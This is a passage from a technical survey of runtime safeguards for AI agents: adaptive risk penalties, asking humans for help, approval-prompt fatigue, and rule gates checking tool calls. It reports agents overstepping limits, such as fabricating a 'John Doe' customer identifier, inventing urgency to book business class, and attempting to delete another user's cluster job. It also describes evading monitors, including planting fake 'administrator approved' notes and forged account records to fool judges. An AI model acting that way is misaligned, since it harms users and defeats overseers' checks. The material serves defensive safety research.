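Here $\alpha$ is the target loss rate and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The formula resembles the Lagrangian update in constrained reinforcement learning, but it runs after every action and involves no retraining. With a target of 5% and $\eta = 0.1$, a full loss raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one action in 20 causes a full loss.

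The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Rearranging the sum shows that the average loss after step $t$ is exactly $\alpha + (\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0)/(\eta(t+1))$, so it can stay far above the target only if the weight keeps rising. But above some threshold $\bar\lambda$ the penalty outweighs any gain in utility, and the system always chooses the baseline. Since the baseline causes no loss, the weight stops rising. It can therefore never exceed $\bar\lambda + \eta$, and this limits how far the average loss can rise above the target:

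$$\frac{1}{t+1} \sum_{k=0}^{t} \ell_k \;-\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac{\bar\lambda - \lambda_0 + \eta}{\eta\,(t+1)}.$$

This limit applies to any sequence of situations, even one an opponent chose to cause trouble. It can be loose at first. If the weight starts at 0, the threshold is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, a target of 5% guarantees a rate of at most 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can gain an advantage by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it, each watching for a different kind of wrong, such as dishonesty or unfairness. The loss counted ethical violations beyond those of the least harmful action available. The figures are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

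| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No constraint | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 15% cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no clear loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced reward by about a fifth. The method also kept harmful code changes near the chosen rates in a software experiment, even with a single overseer.

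A separate gridworld test compared the changing weight with AUP's fixed one. The agent crossed a grid whose animal population rose and fell with the seasons, and harmed any animals in the squares it entered. About 23% of its steps were harmful with either weight, but it earned 70 points with the changing weight and 62 with the fixed one. The fixed weight made the agent wait too long in winter, when there were few animals to harm.

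### Observed losses and a harmless baseline

Hitting the target is weak evidence that the overseers are good. If they are poor, the weight rises and the system falls back on the baseline more often, so the agent becomes less useful but the long-run rate still holds. The proof requires every candidate other than the baseline to receive a penalty above zero. In the folder example, an unscaled weight of $1.3/8$, or about 0.16, is enough to make doing nothing as good as deletion. But if the overseers score deletion exactly like doing nothing, no weight will prevent the deletion.

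The larger requirement is that someone or something must observe the losses, which amount to hazard labels. Random errors in these reports tend to cancel out, and delays with a fixed maximum matter less over time. But a consistent bias remains, just as missing labels distort the measured cost in constrained reinforcement learning. If the judge misses every violation, the records show none, and the weight falls by 0.005 per step, from 0.8 to zero in 160 steps, after which the overseers have no influence.

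The baseline must also be harmless, but the games had no action that did nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations, as counted by separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also used these counts as the loss. The system therefore had a hazard label for every available action before it chose one, and a guard with those labels could have blocked the worst actions directly. A coding agent may not have such labels, because the harm from a deletion may depend on a backup that nobody has checked.

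Finally, the guarantee limits a long-run rate of loss. A 5% target allows about 50 full losses in 1,000 actions, and the weight falls after every harmless action, so the system permits more risk whenever the agent is below its target. Designers can count a lie as a smaller loss than a deleted production database, but the weight rises only after a loss, which is too late if the first loss is the deleted database. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions.

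## Asking a human before acting

If an agent asks before deleting a folder, a colleague who knows that it holds the only copy of a dataset can prevent the loss. A penalty that tightens only after a loss can't prevent the first one. Asking also gets the person's actual judgement, which a learned cost model only predicts. But people have limited time, so a useful agent has to act alone in most cases and choose when to ask.

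### How few questions are enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this choice mathematically. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. The agent's chance of getting through every round is the product of its payoffs. Its regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

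$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Multiplying the payoffs sets a much stricter standard than ordinary learning, where mistakes only need to become rare on average. A spam filter that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds is doing well. If each mistake carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, an agent with the same record would have about one chance in 23,000 of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to approach zero as $T$ grows.

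The agent needs some way to apply an answer to situations it hasn't asked about. The researchers assume "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation $x'$ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\, \|x - x'\|.$$

The right-hand side is the distance between the two situations times a constant $L$.

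Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. With $L = 1$, local generalization caps the risk of a wrong action at 0.005%, and the average is half that. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half its guesses are wrong, it takes about 450,000 risky actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about one in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

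This construction needs far more sections than questions, so that most sections remain unexplored. It also needs far fewer sections than rounds, because each mistake does less harm when sections are narrower. A suitable number of sections always exists if questions become rare relative to rounds. In the worst case, therefore, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

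The mentor in that example has a separate, arbitrary answer for every section. The positive result excludes this case because it requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. A class meets this condition, for example, if its VC dimension is finite and the situations are spread out enough that an adversary can't pick each one exactly. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers.

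The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and usually follows one drawn according to the weights. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently, which limits the number of mistakes. Before acting, it also checks whether the mentor chose the same action in a sufficiently similar past situation, and asks the mentor if not. Local generalization then implies that any mistake it still makes carries only a small risk.

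Without constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds of one-dimensional situations allow about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 0.01%. The agent's total risk is then about one percentage point above the mentor's, and the agent asks roughly 100,000 questions. Over a billion rounds, the extra risk falls to 0.1 percentage points, and the share of rounds with a question falls from 10% to about 3%.

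### Moves that cannot be undone

An agent in the 2024 model only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also requires it to do its job, in a Markov decision process where some moves are permanent and nobody resets the agent. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). The agent can't try both, and without help it can't tell which is which.

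Some earlier guarantees avoid the difficulty by measuring an agent's performance only from the state it has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell is doing as well as possible, since every action there earns the same reward. The 2025 paper instead starts the agent and the mentor in the same state, lets each follow its own path, and compares their total rewards. It proves that the agent's average reward per step catches up with the mentor's while its questions to the mentor become rare.

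The algorithm still asks for help in unfamiliar situations, but a new proof shows that avoiding catastrophe in this way also leads to high reward. The safety guarantee holds for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization, so the payoffs can penalize the agent for drifting away from the states the mentor would reach.

### What the theorems assume about the agent and the mentor

The agent must recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization, the assumption that knowledge about one situation applies to similar ones, with the example of X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the two cases would place them far apart. The agent needs exact distances between situations, though not the description itself. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement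 to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

Two folders on a file server can have the same name, size and age, and differ only in whether they have a backup. If an agent has already deleted the backed-up folder and measures similarity without the backup records, it would treat the other folder as familiar and delete it without asking. The agent would not warn anyone, because it needs those records to know that it should ask.

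The 2025 bound on the number of questions rises with how many numbers it takes to describe the situation. For a million steps, again ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 questions with one number and about 530,000 with ten. The researchers suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce this considerably.

The theorems also guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. In their model, the mentor follows a fixed policy, so it doesn't become less careful as it answers more questions.

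### What approval prompts catch

Coding agents often ask for help through approval prompts, which show the user a proposed command to approve or reject. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of these prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Claude Code's automatic permission checker, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

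The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, so adding the testers would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate too, then after 50 prompts they did barely better than blocking commands at random.

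Anthropic makes the classifier and used these results to justify turning it on by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own code and approving the command did no damage, since only the text on the screen had changed. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. The study is good evidence that people often approve an obviously dangerous command during routine work. It can't show how often developers would do so with their own production database, and it gives no false-block rate for either the testers or the classifier.

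Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

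### Fatigue, habit and unreadable commands

Independent surveys support the claim that many developers approve actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Of these users, 64% often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

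Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts.

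*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports, which probably overstate how careful people are.

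When a reviewer is away from the keyboard, the agent waits and the user loses only time. A reviewer who has stopped reading is more dangerous, because each unread approval looks like informed consent in the log. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system that learned from them would treat approvals given out of fatigue as real permission. Users often make such approvals permanent themselves. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

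Asking a human to review more actions can make a system less safe if the reviewer tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no errors in the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the guard sent this reviewer all 125 proposed actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% of actions it rated riskiest and approved the rest itself, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in people, so the simulation shows only that the effect is possible.

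Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because even early in a session Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. They may have missed some because a command is hard to judge from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

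### Fewer questions and standing rules

One remedy is to let a program handle the routine cases and leave the rest to the reviewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Some participants reviewed every action. Others reviewed only the actions that a model flagged as doubtful, which included all 7 that went beyond the task. The rest set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

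| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model filters the prompts | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User's standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Removing eight harmless prompts didn't make people better at spotting the excessive ones, though a session of 18 actions is probably too short for fatigue to matter much. The standing rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. For private data, "never" would have blocked every excess action and nothing the task required, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. People with standing rules felt no less in control than the others. The experiment suggests that asking fewer questions is not enough, but it can't isolate why the rules failed because the three arrangements differed in several ways. Participants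 also had nothing real at stake.

### Questions that people can answer

Anthropic's usage data suggest that it is better to ask users to approve a plan than to ask them to approve each command. Users approve 97% of individual prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The two rates aren't directly comparable. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. Still, the rejections show that people read plans and have opinions about them.

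People are also well placed to judge a plan, because it concerns what they want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task and 51% when it changes more than they asked for, but only 34% when it is about to run a risky command. Judging a shell command requires knowing what it will do, which a program can often work out more reliably than a person. In the cleanup that Yang and colleagues tested, a program could list the matching files and their owners. The question worth asking the user was whether the job included other people's files, because only the user could answer it.

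A plan can't settle everything, because some gaps appear only once work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured several necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database but only 11% when it had just the task description. Developers seem to want questions both before and during the work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to do so before any change to critical code.

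In early 2026, agents were poor at judging when to ask a human. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when given all the facts, but just under 40% when it had to decide what to ask. None of the four models tested solved more than about a tenth of the programming tasks when they had to make that decision. Newer models may do better, and the skill can be taught. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward for relevant questions that covered the missing facts. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on either kind of task improved its results on the other.

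When an agent asks a question matters as much as what it asks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should carry out one task and refuse or query the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while acting at random would succeed in at most 25%. Some agents noticed the problem only after taking an irreversible step. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled, found no suitable seat and then reported that the rebooking had failed. Skill at holding back was largely independent of skill at the tasks, so better performance on ordinary work is weak evidence that an agent will ask in time.

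Even a well-timed question about a plan protects the user only if the agent then follows the plan. Software has to compare each later command with what the user approved, because asking the user to do it would bring back the prompts that the plan was meant to replace.

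## Written rules checked at every tool call

An office assistant built on a language model sends email and moves money by making tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and supply its arguments, such as the payee and the amount. Because these requests have a fixed form, a program can check each one against written rules before the tool runs. Such a program, called a gate, applies the idea of a shield to language-model agents.

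The water tank's shield needed a model of how the level responds to the valve. A gate usually has no model of the world, only the rules, a record of the calls so far and sometimes access to the tools' databases. Designers can supply these far more easily than a model, but the gate prevents only what some rule describes.

### Rules about order

Many company rules concern the order of actions. An agent that opens a customer's order after identifying the customer is doing its job, but the same call without that identification leaks private data. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system with a small language for such rules. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order. `Forall` restricts every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one call.

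Agent-C translates each rule into logic. In simplified form, the rule for opening order $o$ is

$$\forall t:\ \text{call}_t = \text{open}(o) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t' < t:\ \text{call}_{t'} = \text{find\_user} \,\wedge\, \text{output}_{t'} = \text{owner}(o).$$

Before the agent opens an order $o$, it must have looked up a user, and the lookup must have returned the order's owner. The gate gets $\text{owner}(o)$ from the shop's database through a read-only function that the tool's developers supply.

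A similar function compares a refund's destination with the original payment method. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and runs a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If no continuation of the session could satisfy every rule, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a fixed number of failures, the agent gets an error message.

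Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The table gives results for its 115 retail tasks. DynaGuard uses a language model as the judge. AgentSpec is another rule language, but its rules can't refer to the tools' databases.

| Agent and guard | Runs within the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guard | 37.7% | 25.5% |
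| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guard | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

A correctly built gate will always score 100% against its own rules, so the last column is more informative. Agent-C raised the completion rate for both models, perhaps because it makes the model look for a permitted call instead of just stopping the model. The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the user pursues a forbidden goal, and listed by hand the actions that would count as harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harm in 29% of these runs without a guard and in none with Agent-C. Agent-C increased the average time per task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

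### From a manual to rules

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate a manual written for human staff into rules. Under its example travel policy, the agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left.

One model translates the manual into formal rules. Another reads the same manual, invents example sessions and labels each one compliant or not. An ordinary program applies the rules to these sessions and reports every disagreement. The translator then revises the rules or contests the label, and a third model settles disputes. For a trip from $x$ to $y$, the distance rule becomes

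$$\neg\,\text{book}(x,y)\;\, W\;\, \text{checked}(x,y),$$

where $W$ ("weak until") forbids booking until the check has happened, and forever if it never does.

Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the examples doesn't prove that the rules match the manual. Both sides of the comparison come from language models reading the same text, so a shared misreading would go unnoticed. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 for this step, and compliance dropped when they tried weaker models.

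MENTOR also needs a language model while the agent is working, to turn the user's request and any free-text tool results into fixed labels. Unguarded agents often invented an urgent reason and then tried to book business class. MENTOR prevents this by taking the urgency from the user's request. But if the model mislabels the request, the gate applies a correct rule to incorrect information.

Like a shield, MENTOR treats the session as a game against the environment. It computes which calls would make compliance impossible and which would advance an unfinished duty. If an agent tries to book too early, MENTOR therefore refuses the call and returns advice to check the distance first.

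The researchers measured the share of tasks an agent completed correctly in all five runs. Across four sets of tasks, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 62% to 77%, 49% to 63%, 21% to 40% and 34% to 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained between 3 and 14 percentage points. On a set of banking tasks, the small model Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76%. Guards that blocked calls without giving advice helped less, often because the agent kept repeating the blocked call. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it can't correct what the agent writes to a person.

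### What a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, examines the limits of such gates using an assistant with three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It never transfers more than a fixed amount to any recipient in one day.
- It sends nothing after the user revokes its access.

The transfer cap needs a running total for each recipient and day. If the cap is 100 and 60 has already gone out, the gate blocks a transfer of 50 and allows one of 40. The revocation rule needs only a flag that records whether access has ended. Both checks are exact, provided the gate has a trustworthy clock. For the email rule, the gate can look up the recipient exactly, but it needs a judge, usually a language model, to decide whether the text contains personal data, and that judge can be wrong.

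Even with a perfect judge, a gate can't enforce every rule. Ray requires it to block every violation and not interfere with any compliant sequence of calls. It must also decide before each call takes effect, because it can't undo an email or a payment. A gate can meet these requirements only if every violation happens at a definite step and the gate can identify that step from the record.

To state this formally, let a policy $P$ be a non-empty set of permitted infinite sequences of actions. $P$ is a safety property if every sequence outside it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

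$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\ \forall y:\ x_{\le n}\,y \notin P.$$

Here $x_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ actions of $x$. A gate can enforce $P$ exactly when $P$ is a safety property and a program can always determine, given the judge's answers, whether a finite record is free of violations. Gates built from rule languages can enforce only some of these properties, because they must detect violations with the limited memory and comparisons the language provides.

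If every violation occurs at a definite step, the gate can enforce the rule by blocking the call that would complete the violation. To prove the converse, suppose a forbidden sequence has no definite step at which the violation occurs. Every beginning of that sequence is then also the beginning of a permitted one, so the gate has to allow each call and lets the whole forbidden sequence through.

The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails in this way. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it obstructs an agent that was about to confirm. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would avoid this problem.

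The same limit applies to `After` rules in Agent-C and to unfinished duties in MENTOR. Agent-C can end the session with an error if a required call is missing. MENTOR prevents the agent from declaring itself finished until it has done its duties or used up its calls. In either case, the payment has already been sent. Designers can avoid the problem by requiring confirmation before payment, because that requirement is a safety property.

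Ray also proves that if rules can use two counters that go both up and down, no program can determine for every set of rules whether it would ever block anything. A program can determine this if the rules use only suitably simple comparisons and totals that only grow, as in the transfer cap. A rule that can never take effect looks the same as one that nobody has broken, which is a reason to keep rule languages simple enough for a program to check.

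### The limit set by information

The email rule depends on an imperfect judge. Suppose the judge scores every email high, medium or low for personal data, and the scores are distributed as follows.

| Score | Emails that break the rule | Emails that obey it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% |
| Medium | 25% | 25% |
| Low | 5% | 70% |

A gate that blocks only high-scoring emails misses 30% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of permitted emails. If it also blocks medium-scoring emails, it misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 30% of permitted emails. To keep misses to 10%, it can block every high-scoring email and a random 80% of medium-scoring ones, which wrongly blocks $5\% + 0.8 \times 25\% = 25\%$ of permitted emails.

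The best gate based on these scores blocks the highest scores first and continues down the list until it has caught enough violations. Blocking high scores catches 14 percentage points of violations for every percentage point of wrongful blocks, while blocking medium scores catches one point and blocking low scores catches only a fourteenth of a point.

This is an instance of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. If $I$ is the information available before the call and $\varphi(I)$ is the gate's probability of blocking, the lowest false-block rate for a miss rate of at most $\beta$ is

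$$\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta) = \min_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}[\varphi(I) \mid \text{permitted}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \mathbb{E}[\varphi(I) \mid \text{violating}] \le \beta.$$

Combining several judges or adding further processing can't beat this limit if they all use the same information $I$.

Richer information can lower it. Suppose the gate also receives information about whether an email draws on a personnel file, and that among medium-scoring emails, every violation does but only a fifth of permitted emails do. The gate can then block all high-scoring emails and only the medium-scoring ones that draw on a personnel file. It still misses 5% of violations, but wrongful blocks fall from 30% to 10%. Extra information never makes the best possible gate worse, because that gate could ignore it, but it may make a particular judge less accurate.

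Ray tested whether judges use such information with 123 pairs of cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an office assistant reads. Both cases in a pair had the same call and the same text, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. A judge given only the call can't distinguish the two cases. When Ray included the source, the largest of the three judges, with 7 billion parameters, rated the unauthorized case as riskier in 116 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and scored the two cases equally in the rest, and the smallest judge scored them equally in every pair.

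A designer who wants to guarantee a low miss rate can set the blocking threshold using known violations. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 AgentDojo instructions, 35 of them violations. With a target of at most 5% misses, the resulting thresholds made every judge block every instruction, because each was set using only about 17 violations, too few to guarantee a 5% miss rate. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted instructions.

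The promise is harder to keep over long tasks. If the designer allows a 5% risk over 20 calls and divides it evenly, each call can have a miss rate of at most 0.25%, and the method needs at least 399 known violations before it can allow any call. Setting the threshold from whole recorded sessions avoids this division but requires those sessions to resemble future ones.

An attacker can also change what the judge reads. Ray added a short note to each violation claiming that an administrator had approved it in advance. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Such a note doesn't affect the transfer cap or the revocation flag, because those checks don't read the text.

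### When blocking changes the next attempt

Error rates measured on recorded calls can mislead, because an agent may try something else once a gate blocks it. Ray imagines two agents that behave identically without a gate: their first call may be a violation, but their second never is. After a block, one agent stops, while the other proposes a new call that may also be a violation. If the judge's scores carry no information, a gate that must prevent every violation has to block once for the agent that stops and twice for the agent that tries again. No analysis of their ungated records can tell the two agents apart.

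The best gate therefore has to take the consequences of blocking into account. Let $p$ be the probability that a call is a violation, $w$ the cost of blocking a permitted call and $\lambda$ the weight given to a violation. Let $\Gamma$ be the expected future cost after blocking minus the expected future cost after allowing. The gate should block when

$$\lambda p - w(1-p) \ge \Gamma.$$

If blocking has no effect on later calls, $\Gamma$ is zero and a fixed threshold on $p$ is enough. Otherwise, designers have to learn how the agent responds to blocks, and records made without the gate don't contain that information.

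Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo sessions with planted instructions, first without a gate and then with each of two judges.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls, and the larger judge's effect was small enough to be due to chance. Gemma 2 9B, the reference judge in the test on recorded instructions, didn't significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds tried.

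In a repeat of the 389 sessions where attacks could succeed, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate and 5 only with it. For the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate may be random variation, because successful attacks on the ungated agent in these sessions fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs. This weakens them as evidence that blocking changes later behaviour, which Ray takes them to prove.

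Dantas and colleagues conclude in their August 2026 survey that blocking individual unsafe actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely. They rely on the experiment by Sah and colleagues, in which a verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions but agents seldom completed a task within the rules. Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study on one benchmark.

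The 94% comes from one model on retail tasks. That model completed 0% of those tasks within the rules without a verifier and 0.6% with one, so the verifier can't have caused the failure. The data fit this simpler explanation, that the model was already failing, better than the survey's explanation that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. The agent's usual violation was to make up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a user hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345. The database accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

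The survey's conclusion still holds, because blocking a forbidden call doesn't give the agent a permitted one. Agent-C and MENTOR did better on similar tasks by helping the agent find a permitted call.

### Hazards without a rule

A rule that requires only a successful customer lookup would not have stopped the John Doe run, because the lookup succeeded. Sah and colleagues propose another rule that every identifier must have appeared in an earlier tool result. Until somebody writes that rule, the gate approves the call and logs nothing unusual. Such gaps are unavoidable because a rule that sets a condition on calls to one tool is automatically satisfied by a call to any other tool, so an action that nobody thought of satisfies every such rule.

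In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five general rules that required approval before an agent deleted things, disabled protections, made payments, sent data out or changed device settings. Applied to recorded AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged 70% of 1,931 successful attacks and 29% of 123 harmless runs. The researchers also used 483 recorded attacks made up of individually ordinary calls. In 136 of these, none of the five rules covered the final, harmful action, such as editing a spam filter or changing a calendar.

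The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. A live system that records approvals might block fewer harmless runs. More specific rules also reduce false alarms. When the payment rule flagged only payments to payees who had never appeared in the account records, the share of harmless banking runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, but detection of attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%.

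However, an attacker could defeat this rule by planting a line that looked like an account record. The trick made 94% of the flagged transfers look legitimate. Kekatos and colleagues stopped it by accepting only payees returned by a lookup the agent itself had made, and neither rate changed. An attacker who controlled the database could still defeat the rule.

These gates use block-lists, so they allow any action the rules don't mention, whereas an allow-list would block it. The class of rules that Ray shows to be checkable handles omissions like an allow-list, since any case the conditions don't cover counts as a violation.

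A block-list with a missing rule lets a harmful call through without a warning, like the permissive guard in the file-deletion example. An allow-list, like the cautious guard, stops every call that nobody thought to list, whether harmful or useful, and designers can add the missing permissions as users complain.

An allow-list gives no protection against harmful uses of a permitted tool. A payments assistant must be able to make transfers, so its safety still depends on rules about payees and amounts. The difficulty is greatest for coding agents, whose main tool can run any shell command and so do almost anything. Without that tool the agent could do little, so the rules have to distinguish between commands, and the effect of a command often depends on files and programs that its text doesn't show.

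## Automatic approval of a coding agent's actions

A fixed list of rules has trouble separating dangerous shell commands from routine ones. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to judge whether each proposed action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorized it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

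The classifier is meant mainly for agents that try to help and go too far. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

### Three tiers and two stages

Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without a check, and so do commands the user has approved in advance. File edits inside the project folder also skip the check, because users can review them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to the classifier.

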